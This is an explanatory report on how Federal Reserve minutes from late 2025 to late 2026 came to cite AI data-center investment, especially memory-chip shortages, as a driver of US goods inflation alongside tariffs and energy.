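# AI investment and goods inflation in the Federal Reserve's September 2026 minutes

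## What are the Fed's minutes, and how does it measure goods inflation?

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. A committee of its officials meets about every six weeks to set short-term interest rates, and the Fed publishes a written summary of the discussion, called minutes, three weeks after each meeting. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026), published on 7 October, reports that several officials linked the fast rise in goods prices to artificial intelligence (AI). They said the effects of the "AI buildout", the surge of investment in data centers, chips and power for AI, seemed to be growing while those of tariffs, the taxes on imports, waned. The significance of that remark depends on who these officials are, how the minutes describe their number, and what the Fed means by goods inflation.

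### The committee and its target

The committee is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). According to the Federal Reserve's *Who is on the Federal Open Market Committee?*, it has up to 12 voters: up to seven governors, who sit on the Fed's Board in Washington; the president of the New York Fed, one of the 12 regional Reserve Banks; and four of the other 11 regional presidents, who vote in one-year turns. The remaining seven presidents attend and speak but don't vote, which brings the total to as many as 19 people. The minutes call all of them "participants" and only the voters "members", so a view held by "several participants" may be held partly by people without a vote.

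The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has eight scheduled meetings a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the FOMC and when does it meet?*, but that may change. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, suggested at the July meeting that the number be cut to six, according to FXStreet's *115 words, six meetings* (2026). In November, Raw Story's *Silence by Trump’s Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) described him as already reducing how often the committee votes on rates.

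US law gives the Fed two objectives, maximum employment and stable prices. The FOMC defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). Warsh told reporters on 16 September that inflation had been above the target for more than five years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The committee had just raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3¾ to 4 percent. Inflation has not slowed much since. PCE prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and 3.3 percent excluding food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026).

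### What goes into the minutes

*The FOMC meeting minutes* (Meade, Burk and Josselyn, 2015) describes how a meeting runs. Fed staff first report on financial markets. In the "economic go-round" that follows, staff economists present the state of the economy and the outlook, and every participant gives a view. The regional presidents often pass on what businesses in their districts have told them. A second go-round deals with policy. The staff set out options, the participants debate them and the wording of the public statement, and the members vote.

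The Fed releases a short statement the same day. The minutes follow 21 days after the meeting, a schedule the committee adopted in December 2004. Before that, the Fed held each set back until after the next meeting. Ben Bernanke, Fed chair in 2006, told colleagues that year that the statement gives something close to the committee's median view, while the minutes "try to express the range of views and discussion around the table". The minutes attribute views to "some" or "a few" participants without naming them, and only the record of the vote identifies anyone who disagreed with the decision. Full transcripts, with names, come out after about five years, so the public will not learn who made the September 2026 remarks about AI until the early 2030s.

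The minutes have had six sections since mid-2009, according to *Micro Minutes* (Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun, 2026). One covers market developments and the Fed's own operations. Three come from the staff: a review of the economy, a review of financial conditions, and a forecast. Another gives the participants' views, and the last covers the members' decision. News reports often combine the staff's and participants' views as what "the Fed" thinks, although policymakers may not fully share the staff's views. In September both groups brought up AI and prices, in separate sections. Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun also found that the minutes of Warsh's first two meetings were the shortest since September 2008, with cuts spread over most of the sections.

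### "Several", "some" and "many"

The minutes use a small set of counting words, rather than names or tallies, to show how many participants held a view. Josselyn and Meade (2017), in *The FOMC meeting minutes*, rank them from largest to smallest: all, all but one, almost all, most (or a majority), many, some, several, few, a couple (or two), one. The phrase "a number of" is unranked and means only "more than one". The ranking doesn't assign numbers to the words, and the Fed publishes none. A 2005 list by two other Fed authors did not include "some"; Meade and colleagues added it in 2015 without ranking it, and the 2017 list places it one step above "several".

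Analysts still try to infer numbers from the wording. In July 2026 the committee voted nine to three against raising rates immediately. FXStreet noted that, according to the minutes of that meeting, "several" participants favored an immediate rise and "a few" of them gave one particular reason for it. If "a couple" means two, "a few" should mean at least three, and "several", the larger group here, at least four. Only three members voted for the rise, so at least one supporter must have been a Reserve Bank president without a vote.

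The reasoning yields only a minimum and depends on the drafters having used the words strictly. Applied to September, it would put "several participants" at four or more, but below the ten needed for a majority of 19. The words also cover only people who voiced a view, so a participant who said nothing about AI may have agreed, disagreed or had no opinion. Josselyn and Meade found that in the years up to 2016, words of near-unanimity made up only about 30 percent of the counting words in the participants' paragraphs, so "several" is not a sign of an unusually split committee.

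### Two price indexes

The United States has two main measures of consumer prices. The better known is the consumer price index (CPI), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks what urban households pay out of their own pockets. The other is the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which covers what people living in the country pay for goods and services and what others pay on their behalf (*Personal Consumption Expenditures Price Index*, 2026). For example, the PCE index includes an operation paid for by an employer's insurance, which the CPI excludes.

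Much of the raw price data in the PCE index comes from the CPI survey, so the two usually move together. The investment firm PIMCO groups their differences into three types. The first is scope, as in the example of the insured operation. The second is the formula, because the PCE index accounts better than the CPI for shoppers switching to cheaper alternatives when a price rises. The third is the weights, or the share of total spending each index assigns to a category. Shelter makes up about 34 percent of the CPI but about 16 percent of the PCE index, so all other categories together carry more weight in the PCE index.

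Energy and food prices often swing for reasons that have little to do with the underlying trend, so economists also watch "core" inflation, which excludes them. (The PCE version still includes some food, such as restaurant meals.) At the September meeting, the staff estimated that PCE inflation had been 3.8 percent in the 12 months to August and core PCE inflation 3.4 percent. They also gave figures of 3.6 and 3.2 percent, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to change how it prices a few categories, including consumer software. Warsh used the lower pair at the press conference. The change took effect on 30 September 2026, so anyone comparing figures from before and after that date has to check which method was used.

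In the same remarks, Warsh put core PCE inflation at 3.2 percent and core CPI inflation at about 2.4 percent. PCE inflation has historically run 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points below CPI inflation, by PIMCO's figures, but by the spring of 2026 it was 0.6 points above. PIMCO attributed much of the reversal to differences in the indexes' weights, particularly the greater weight the PCE index gives to technology products, whose prices were rising quickly.

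These products fall mostly under "core goods", the physical things people buy other than food and energy, such as computers, phones, cars, clothes and furniture. The PCE index also counts consumer software as a core good, even though people now rarely buy it as a physical product. The weights in the PCE index and the CPI differ most for software. The category has the same name in both, but in March 2026 it made up 1.2 percent of the core PCE index, more than 30 times its 0.035 percent share of the core CPI, according to *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026).

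The two agencies use different sources for their weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households what they spend, and in 2024 the average household reported spending $27.52 on software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis starts from the 2017 Economic Census, in which sellers reported what share of their sales went to consumers. Consumer sales in this category came to almost $95 billion. It is unclear which estimate is more accurate, since households may forget purchases and sellers may count some people who buy software for work as consumers. Hardware also has a small weight in the CPI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI* gives computers and related devices 0.262 percent of the index as of December 2024. All information technology together made up 1.644 percent, and more than half of that was internet service.

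### How much one product can add

Weights matter because they determine a category's contribution, the part of the inflation rate that comes from that category alone. To a good approximation,

contribution = share of spending × change in price.

If a category accounts for 1 percent of consumer spending and its price rises by 15 percent, it adds 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 percentage points to inflation. If all other prices together contribute 2 percentage points, the inflation rate is 2.15 percent. A large price rise in a small category can therefore add much less to inflation than a modest rise in a large one.

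The difference in software's weight helps explain the gap between the two indexes. By the same formula, a 50 percent rise in software prices would add about half a percentage point to core PCE inflation but less than 0.02 points to core CPI inflation.

Multiplying this way works well for small price changes but overstates the effect of large ones. Between November 2025 and March 2026, measured software prices rose at an annualized rate of 73 percent, the increase they would have reached had that pace lasted a full year. Software is 5.1 percent of core goods in the PCE index, so plain multiplication gives a contribution to core goods inflation of 3.7 percentage points. Barbarino and colleagues put it at 2.8 because they multiplied the average of the starting and ending spending shares by the change in the logarithm of the price, which is closer to how the PCE index works. The same correction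 lowers the result in the 15 percent example from 0.15 to 0.14.

The apparent size of a price rise also depends on the total it is measured against and the period covered. The software surge that added 2.8 points to core goods inflation added only about 0.66 points to core inflation as a whole, because core goods are a little under a quarter of the core index (1.2 divided by 5.1). The rest is services such as rent and health care. By the same arithmetic, core goods prices rising at 4 percent add nearly one percentage point to core inflation. Over 12 months, software contributed about 0.1 points to core inflation, because that period included months when software was still getting cheaper. Both figures for software's contribution to core inflation are correct. Readers need to know the index, total and period to interpret an estimate of what AI has added to inflation.

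### The size of the AI buildout

Most of the money comes from a few very large technology companies, the "hyperscalers", which build and run most of the data centers. In July, Rugaber (2026) reported in *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* that four of them, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, would invest about $720 billion during the year, mostly in data centers. PIMCO reported that the hyperscalers had raised their investment plans earlier in 2026 from an already very fast pace, and called AI-related investment the main driver of US investment spending over the past year.

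Almost none of the spending on AI data centers is consumer spending. When Microsoft buys servers, the national accounts record the purchase as business investment. In the September minutes, the staff likewise credited the buildout with robust growth in business investment and strong imports of high-tech equipment. The PCE index covers what households buy and what others buy for them, so a doubling in the price of AI servers would not directly change it. Data center spending can affect the index only indirectly, by raising the price of something households also pay for, such as electricity or the memory chips in laptops.

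## What did the September 2026 minutes say about AI and goods prices?

The participants cited AI in explaining both inflation in general and goods prices. On inflation in general, they had not seen "sufficient progress on lowering inflation in recent months", according to the minutes as quoted by Kitco News (2026). They said that events abroad had pushed up crude oil and fuel prices and that "surging AI-related investments were contributing to inflation pressures". Kitco and MarketWatch's *Fed's minutes show no appetite for a series of interest-rate hikes* (2026) both attribute this view to the participants as a group, and MarketWatch identifies the events abroad as the war with Iran.

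Several participants also observed that core goods prices were still rising fast. They said that the AI buildout's effects "appeared to increase" as those of higher tariffs "waned".

### The remark on core goods

The wording is more cautious about AI than about tariffs. AI's effects "appeared to increase", while those of tariffs "waned". If "appeared to" applied to both, the second verb would be "wane". One plausible reason for the difference is that tariff dates and rates are published, whereas economists have to infer how much of a laptop's price comes from data centers competing for the same chips. The drafters were condensing what several people said, so the choice of one verb is only weak evidence that those people were less sure about AI. The remark includes no figure for the effect of AI or tariffs.

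"Waned" refers to tariffs' effect on how fast prices were rising. That effect can fade while prices stay at their new, higher level, so shoppers could still have been paying more because of tariffs.

The statement in the minutes is also only about goods. In its opening summary, Kitco reports that several officials see AI's effects on "core inflation" growing, which is a much broader claim because core goods make up less than a quarter of the core index. Kitco also calls the speakers "FOMC members", though some may not have had a vote.

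"Many participants" thought that the longer energy prices stayed high, the greater the risk that rising costs in some sectors would lead to broader price pressures. In the minutes, "many" means more participants than "several", so more of them shared this concern about energy than made the observation about AI and goods.

### The staff's explanation

The Fed's staff economists explained why inflation in August 2026 (3.8 percent in total and 3.4 percent core, by the old method) was higher than a year earlier, whereas the several participants were explaining why goods prices were still rising fast. The staff attributed the increase "mostly" to the effects of past tariff increases, higher energy and input costs from geopolitical developments, and higher prices for technology-related consumer goods, which they linked to the AI buildout.

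The staff applied "mostly" to all of these causes together and did not estimate how much each contributed. Tariffs may be listed first because they contributed the most or because they came first in time.

The staff's list doesn't contradict the remark about waning tariffs, because tariffs can be a main reason inflation is higher than a year ago and still be adding less than they did a few months ago. Total inflation edged up in August, mainly because consumer energy prices rose after falling for two months, while core inflation was unchanged. A steady core rate is consistent with a growing AI effect offsetting a fading tariff effect, but also with many other combinations, so the August figures don't show whether this offset is occurring.

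The staff and the participants also saw different ways for AI to raise prices. The staff pointed to particular consumer products, while the participants' general statement was about investment, which can also raise prices by adding to demand throughout the economy. Some officials thought the AI boom might lift total demand beyond what companies could supply, according to a Washington Post article summarized in Chinese in Eastmoney's *美联储官员：AI投资激增加剧了美国通胀压力* (2026) ("Fed officials: surge in AI investment adds to US inflation pressure").

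In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* for July, the staff attributed higher core goods inflation largely to the combination of tariffs and AI-related price pressures. Their September review of the economy did not explain core goods inflation separately.

AI also comes up in the September minutes outside the discussion of consumer prices. The manager of the Fed's market operations reported that yields on US government bonds maturing in two to ten years had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the previous meeting. Market commentators attributed the rise partly to competition for capital from companies borrowing heavily to build AI infrastructure. Investors were still demanding considerable extra yield to hold the hyperscalers' bonds, and the companies that benefit directly from AI investment had outperformed the rest of the stock market. The staff noted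 that demand for high-tech goods was supporting factories abroad. They also listed the possible economic effects of AI investment and adoption among the main uncertainties in their forecast, according to Kitco.

The Post's analysis of Fed minutes, as summarized by Eastmoney, found that officials rarely talked about AI a year ago and now do so often. This is good evidence that AI has become a large subject at the Fed, but weaker evidence about goods prices, because many of the mentions concern bonds, shares or imports.

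### Did officials blame AI "rather than tariffs"?

The Post also drew a stronger conclusion about goods. In Eastmoney's summary, taken from the Chinese technology site ITHome, officials were increasingly inclined to see AI infrastructure, not tariffs, as the main factor behind the continued rise in goods prices. Some of that strength may come from the retelling. The same summary also says that AI's effect showed signs of growing while that of tariffs was gradually weakening, which is close to the original.

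"Growing" and "weakening" describe the direction in which two effects are moving, while "main factor" is a claim about their size. An example with invented numbers shows how far apart those are. Suppose that in the spring tariffs added 2 percentage points to core goods inflation and AI added half a point. By September, either of two things might have happened:

| Percentage points | Spring | September, tariffs still larger | September, AI now larger |
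|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| AI buildout | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Core goods inflation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In both scenarios for September, goods prices are still rising fast, AI's effect has grown and the effect of tariffs has shrunk. What the several participants said is consistent with both scenarios, so it doesn't show whether AI or tariffs have the larger effect.

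Most readers will take "main factor" to mean the biggest part of the increase they see in the shops, which the participants didn't claim. The Post's version is accurate in a narrower sense, because in both cases AI explains why goods inflation hasn't slowed. If AI's effect had stayed at half a point, core goods inflation would have dropped to 2.4 percent in one case and 1.8 percent in the other. The summary's phrase about a "continued" rise fits this narrower reading.

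The participants' general statement gives the Post some further support, because it mentions oil and AI investment but not tariffs. In June, participants had listed the lingering effects of tariffs first among the causes, in the passage that TrendMacro's *FOMC Minutes* (2026) reproduces. PBS's *Many Fed officials think higher rates will be needed* reported that officials were still worried about tariffs in July, alongside the Iran war and AI. Dropping tariffs from the general explanation looks like a real shift in emphasis, but it doesn't mean participants had decided that tariffs no longer matter. Several participants described the effects of tariffs as waning, and the staff still listed them among the causes.

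It is also unclear whether "officials" in general held the view. The remark about core goods came from several participants, out of the 19 officials MarketWatch counted behind the September decision. Eastmoney's summary also says Fed officials expect inflation to reach 2 percent only in 2029, but MarketWatch attributes that date to the staff's forecast. Kitco quotes the participants as having "generally expected" inflation to decline toward 2 percent "over the medium term", with no year given.

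In short, several officials thought AI was taking over from tariffs as the force keeping goods inflation high. The phrase "taking over" leaves open how far the change had gone by September.

### How the coverage shifted

On the day of the release, most reporters paid little attention to AI. Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) covered the officials' differing reasons for raising interest rates. It didn't mention AI and still described the problem as "energy, tariff and other price shocks". Ruberry's *US Fed minutes show bank is unlikely to hike rates in October* (2026) and Barrett's *Another interest rate hike could be coming before the end of year* (2026) both led with the next rate decision. MarketWatch mentioned AI in part of one sentence, alongside the war.

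That emphasis was reasonable. "Most" participants expected another rate increase by the end of the year, while only "several" made the point about AI and goods. In the passages Kitco quotes on the reasons for the September increase, participants didn't name AI but spoke more broadly of "stronger-than-expected demand or further adverse supply shocks". AI investment could be part of that demand and a chip shortage could be one of those shocks, but both phrases could also cover many other things.

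Kitco was the exception on the first day, mentioning AI and tariffs in the opening sentence of its report. The article's web address includes the words "AI buildout replaces tariffs", but "replaces" is too strong if it means that the tariff effect had gone. The article itself uses the Fed's word, "waned".

The day before the Fed released the minutes, *SF Fed president* (Brown and Irwin, 2026) had already listed AI with tariffs and energy in its headline. In that interview, Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, said that demand from AI could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up.

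Schneider (2026), who also wrote the Reuters article of 7 October, returned to the subject on 19 October in *Fed sees AI boom adding to inflation headache*. The article described the AI boom as "increasingly acknowledged at the Federal Reserve as helping drive inflation". The minutes support that wording well, because both the staff and the participants had named AI as a cause, and "helping" allows for other causes, such as oil and tariffs.

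On the same day, Almazora (2026) went further in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote*, writing that officials were increasingly treating AI investment as "a lasting source of inflation". The article draws on both the minutes and later remarks by Warsh and two Reserve Bank presidents, Austan Goolsbee and Beth Hammack. The minutes themselves give little support to the word "lasting". The staff expected core inflation to edge down over the rest of 2026, though they thought their inflation forecast was more likely to prove too low than too high. According to Eastmoney's summary, officials generally expected AI investment to raise productivity and output over the next few years, but were unsure how large those gains would be or when they would come.

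## How did the Fed's explanation of goods inflation change over the year?

In autumn 2025, Fed staff and participants blamed tariffs for rising goods prices, and the few participants who connected AI with prices thought it might hold them down. By June 2026, both groups named AI investment as a cause of higher prices. Most of the change came between the March and June meetings. The table shows how the staff explained the rise in core goods inflation from a year earlier, and what participants said about AI and prices, at the nine meetings up to September 2026.

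| Meeting | Staff on core goods inflation | Participants on AI and prices |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No separate explanation | Nothing in their remarks on inflation |
| October 2025 | No separate explanation | A few: automation and AI may limit price rises |
| December 2025 | Largely tariffs | A number of: AI may allow growth without price pressures |
| January 2026 | Largely tariffs | Nothing in their remarks on inflation |
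| March 2026 | Largely tariffs | Nothing in their remarks on inflation |
| April 2026 | Largely tariffs | Several: AI investment will probably raise costs in a range of industries |
| June 2026 | Largely tariffs and AI | Generally: AI investment is one cause of higher inflation. Many: it will keep pushing up technology and electricity prices |
| July 2026 | Largely tariffs and AI | Several: limited to select categories so far. Several others: broader, now or soon. A few: too early to know |
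| September 2026 | No separate explanation | Several: the effect on core goods appears to be growing |

### Tariffs as the main explanation

At the committee's September 2025 meeting, the staff estimated that core inflation had been 2.9 percent in August. Participants generally thought that year's tariff increases had raised inflation, although some had expected a bigger effect by then, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 16–17, 2025* (2025). A couple thought inflation would be close to 2 percent without the tariffs, while a few others said progress on inflation had stalled even excluding their effects. By the next meeting, "several" participants thought inflation was close to the target apart from tariffs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, October 28–29, 2025* (2025).

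AI came up at the October meeting mostly in discussions of share prices, investment and jobs. The manager of the Fed's market operations said optimism about AI had lifted the shares of the largest technology companies. Many participants pointed to heavy spending on AI and data centers, and several worried that share prices could fall sharply if investors lost faith in the technology. The minutes don't record anyone saying that the spending was raising prices.

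The staff began explaining core goods inflation separately in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, December 9–10, 2025* (2025). They "largely attributed" a pickup in core goods inflation to higher tariffs, and used nearly the same wording at the next three meetings. Most participants in December also thought tariffs had raised core inflation by raising goods prices. Some relayed reports from businesses of persistent cost pressures unrelated to tariffs, which the minutes don't specify. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, January 27–28, 2026* (2026), participants generally attributed above-target inflation largely to core goods.

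Measured software prices had already begun to surge by then, but the staff were explaining 12-month inflation, to which software had still contributed little. Their explanation could therefore have been right for the 12-month rate while missing a change in the most recent months.

### AI as a reason for lower inflation

In late 2025, the participants who connected AI with prices expected it to help limit price increases. In October, a few suggested that automation and AI might be making businesses more productive, which would protect their profit margins and let them pass on less of their higher costs. For example, a company that can handle more orders with the same staff may be able to absorb part of a tariff without raising its prices.

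In December, "a number of" participants said that technological progress, possibly including AI, could let the whole economy grow faster without creating price pressures. Fast growth can ordinarily push up prices because spending outruns what companies can produce. If AI lets companies produce more, that problem is smaller. These participants added that it is hard to tell, while the economy is growing fast, whether that growth will create price pressures.

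In January and March, several participants still expected higher productivity to restrain inflation, though they spoke of "technological" developments and didn't name AI. When participants discussed the economy in March, they mentioned AI only in connection with jobs and growth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, March 17–18, 2026* (2026). Many said businesses were likely to delay or reduce hiring in anticipation of using AI.

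Participants still thought AI could lower inflation after they began to blame it for higher prices. In both June and July, some said that the use of AI would "eventually" reduce production costs. The two views are compatible because building data centers adds to demand for chips, steel and electricity now, whereas using AI may make companies more productive later. The main change during 2026 was that participants paid more attention to the near-term costs.

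### When AI first appeared as a cause

The April 2026 minutes are the first to cite AI as a source of higher prices. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, April 28–29, 2026* (2026), several participants said that price pressures from strong AI investment "would likely raise input costs for a range of industries". This prediction concerned what businesses pay for materials, parts and energy, and didn't mention the prices consumers pay.

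Some participants at the same meeting said that price increases in information technology had contributed to recent inflation, but the minutes don't connect these increases with AI. A few of them added that software was contributing meaningfully to the rise in core inflation, but that its price might be a poor guide to future inflation. Stephen Miran, then a Fed governor, attended the meeting. He co-wrote the paper on measuring software inflation described earlier, but the minutes don't show whether he was among those who raised the point.

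In April, the staff still blamed tariffs for most of the rise in core goods inflation. But their reasons inflation might last longer than they expected included one they hadn't given in March, new pressure on prices in a few categories, which seemed to have nothing to do with tariffs or energy. The warning doesn't mention AI, but it suggests the staff had noticed price increases that their usual explanation didn't cover.

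### June: the staff name AI

The staff changed their explanation at the next meeting. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026), they judged that the rise in core goods inflation largely reflected "the effects of tariffs and AI-related price pressures". They also listed the surge in demand from the AI buildout among the reasons total and core inflation were higher than a year earlier. As in September, they gave no separate figures for tariffs and AI.

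AI investment had also begun to affect the staff's inflation forecast. In April they had expected inflation to be close to 2 percent by the end of 2027, but in June they expected it to be about 2 percent in 2028. They attributed their higher forecast for 2026 and 2027 to recent data, higher costs from the war in the Middle East, and upward pressure on consumer prices from AI investment. The minutes don't show how much of the revision was due to AI.

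Participants made a similar shift. They "generally" attributed higher inflation to tariffs, supply disruptions from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and demand created by AI investment. "Generally" suggests broad agreement, though it isn't in the ranked list of counting words. This is the first time the minutes show participants blaming AI investment for inflation that had already happened.

In June, many participants also thought that strong demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity. Only part of that prediction concerns core goods, since electricity counts as energy. A larger group, most participants, said that growth faster than the economy could sustain, driven partly by AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. They were concerned about total demand, which could also raise the prices of goods and services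 unrelated to AI.

The new wording is more likely a response to new price data than a result of a change in personnel, although the June meeting came soon after Warsh became chair. The only difference between the 12 people who voted in April and the 12 who voted in July is that Warsh had replaced Miran. The staff had also pointed to unexplained price pressures in April, while Jerome Powell was still chair.

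### July: disagreement about how far the effect had spread

In July the staff kept their explanation of core goods inflation, but participants disagreed about the scale of AI's effect. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several thought that the effects on consumer prices had "so far been limited to select categories". Several others thought that AI investment was already raising prices more broadly by adding to total demand, or would fairly soon. A few participants said it was too early to know whether AI would raise inflation broadly and persistently or mainly make some products more expensive relative to others.

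That last distinction matters because higher laptop prices need not cause lasting inflation. If laptop prices rise once and then hold steady, they stop adding to the annual inflation rate after a year. Other prices may also rise more slowly if people who spend more on a laptop have less to spend elsewhere. But if AI investment raises demand throughout the economy, many prices can rise together and keep rising.

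Some participants said that chips and steel for data centers had become much more expensive, and that there had also been pressure on the prices of smartphones, computer equipment, software and electricity. The list includes both things data centers buy and things households buy, but it doesn't show how much of the price increase in the first group passed through to the second.

Participants were also less inclined to blame tariffs for new price increases. Several thought businesses had largely finished passing earlier tariff increases on to customers. Some said that underlying inflation looked high even without the items most directly affected by tariffs and energy. Nine months earlier, several participants had thought that inflation would be close to the target if not for tariffs. The two remarks aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one subtracts an estimate of the tariff effect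 and the later one leaves out whole categories of products. Still, tariffs alone no longer seemed to account for the gap between inflation and the target. AI could explain part of the rest, but so could other things. In July, for example, some participants noted that prices were still rising fast in services other than housing.

### October 2026: strained supply and wider pressure

After the September remark about AI's growing effect on core goods, more participants raised the subject in October. The Federal Reserve published the minutes of that meeting, *FOMC Minutes, October 27-28, 2026* (2026), on 18 November. *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that "many" participants said demand for AI-related products was "continuing to strain supply and raise prices of technology-related consumer goods". Several also said that price pressure was spreading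 "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction".

The October remark is firmer than earlier ones. In June, "many" participants predicted that AI would keep pushing up technology prices, and in October "many" said that it was doing so. They attributed this to a shortage caused by demand, with buyers wanting more of certain products than manufacturers could supply. Earlier that year, when participants spoke of supply problems, they usually meant disruption caused by the conflict in the Middle East.

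The remark about wider pressure could mean that costs were rising for companies that compete with data centers for parts, or that AI spending was raising demand in general. It refers to industries, so it doesn't show that consumers were already paying more for a wider range of goods. In July, "several" participants had also thought that the effects were already broad or soon would be, so the wording doesn't indicate that this group had grown.

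By October, participants had been naming AI as a cause of inflation for months, so it was new only in comparison with 2025. Lichtenberg presents it as the new cause in the October minutes and energy as the familiar one. Energy remained the more common concern. The "vast majority" of participants said that high energy prices were still feeding inflation, compared with the "many" who spoke about AI and technology goods.

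### What the counting words and mentions can show

In the minutes, the participants who said that AI was raising prices, or would raise them, were "several" in April, "many" in June, "several" in September and "many" again in October. Their claims differed between meetings, so these words don't show that support for the idea fell over the summer and then recovered. In June, many participants predicted that AI would raise technology and electricity prices, while in September several said that its effect on core goods prices was growing as the effect of tariffs faded. A participant could agree with the first claim and have no opinion on the second.

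According to Eastmoney's summary, a Washington Post analysis of how often officials mention AI found that they rarely discussed it a year earlier and often do now. The summary gives no numbers or method, but a simple count of mentions in the minutes is consistent with that finding. The table below shows how many times "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appears in the participants' discussion of the economy and financial stability, excluding the paragraphs on interest rates and the Fed's own finances. The last column counts only their remarks on inflation.

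| Meeting | Core inflation, staff's latest estimate (percent) | Mentions of AI | Mentions in remarks on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2025 | 2.8 | 5 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 2.8 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 3.0 | 4 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 3.0 | 5 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | 4 | 1 |
| June 2026 | 3.4 | 9 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 3.3 | 18 | 4 |

The last column supports the timeline in the minutes, in which AI entered the discussion of inflation in earnest in June. The total is much less informative about prices, because it doubled between June and July while the number of mentions in remarks on inflation stayed at four and core inflation fell slightly. Five of the nine extra mentions concerned jobs, and the other four came from a discussion of financial stability, which participants had not covered separately in June.

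Even in remarks on inflation, not every mention of AI links it to higher prices. The one mention in October 2025 was about AI helping companies avoid price increases, and one of the four in June and one of the four in July were about AI lowering costs in the future.

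## How does spending on data centers raise the price of consumer goods?

AI spending raises the price of consumer goods mainly through memory chips, which both data centers and consumer devices need. AI servers use large amounts of memory, and the few companies that make it can't add factories quickly, so they shift existing capacity toward server products. Makers of phones, laptops and game consoles then pay more for the remaining supply and raise their own prices. AI spending can also affect consumer prices through software, metals and electricity, but those effects are smaller or harder to trace.

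### The memory shortage

An AI model is a set of billions of numbers that processors have to read repeatedly while the model runs. Data center operators keep those numbers in fast working memory, or DRAM. Much of it is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Operators keep files and training data on storage drives, many of which contain another kind of memory chip, NAND flash. Phones and laptops also contain DRAM and NAND flash.

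Demand from data centers has grown rapidly. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and are projected to spend close to $1 trillion a year by 2027. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, July 2026) described high-bandwidth memory as "becoming a binding constraint" as AI models grow. Operators can have the buildings and processors they need and still be short of memory.

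Memory supply can't grow as quickly as demand. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, according to Soto and colleagues, and a dominant share of high-bandwidth memory. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip. In the meantime, manufacturers can switch existing factories to server memory, which currently earns more. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up more factory capacity than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so shifting production to it reduces the total amount of memory the industry makes.

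An example with invented numbers shows why a modest shift can cause a very large price rise. Suppose factories can make 100 units of memory, of which data centers buy 30 and device makers 70. Data center operators now want 50 and will pay whatever it takes to get them. Device makers have to manage with 50 units, and the price has to rise until they are willing to buy that little. How far it rises depends on their elasticity of demand, the percentage by which they cut purchases when the price goes up by 1 percent:

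new price ÷ old price = (70 ÷ 50)^(1 ÷ elasticity).

The price about doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises to 5.4 times its old level if it is 0.2. A low elasticity is plausible in the short run. A laptop doesn't work without memory, and memory is usually a fairly small part of its cost, so a manufacturer would rather pay double for memory than stop selling laptops.

Actual price increases have been about this large. Economists at JPMorgan Chase estimated in July that the cost of some memory chips would rise by as much as 400 percent, to five times the original price, between 2024 and the end of 2026, Rugaber reported. This is an upper limit rather than an average, because it covers the chips whose prices rose most and part of it was still a forecast.

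A rise in memory prices reaches device makers at different times. Large makers usually buy memory under contracts that fix the price for some months, while smaller ones often pay the spot price, which is the current market rate. A large maker's costs can therefore keep rising after the spot price levels off, as its old contracts run out.

### Prices between the factory and the shop

US producer prices, the prices that companies receive for what they make, show the increase spreading from chips to the products that contain them. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026), a June note for the Richmond Fed, collects several of these price series. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026), an article for the brokerage Charles Schwab, adds figures for storage devices.

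| US producer prices | Rise over 12 months | Year to | How unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 26.0% | April 2026 | Record since 1984 |
| Computer storage devices | 32% | June 2026 | Record |
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 7.8% | February 2026 | Record since 1995 |

Storage device prices rose 23 percent in the first half of 2026, after an implied rise of only about 7 percent in the second half of 2025. The 2026 increase was uneven, with jumps of 8.8 percent in January and 8.7 percent in June.

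The smaller rise for computers is expected, because a computer's price also covers its screen, case, battery, processor and assembly. But the figures in the table are for different months, and part of the gap may reflect the earlier date for computers.

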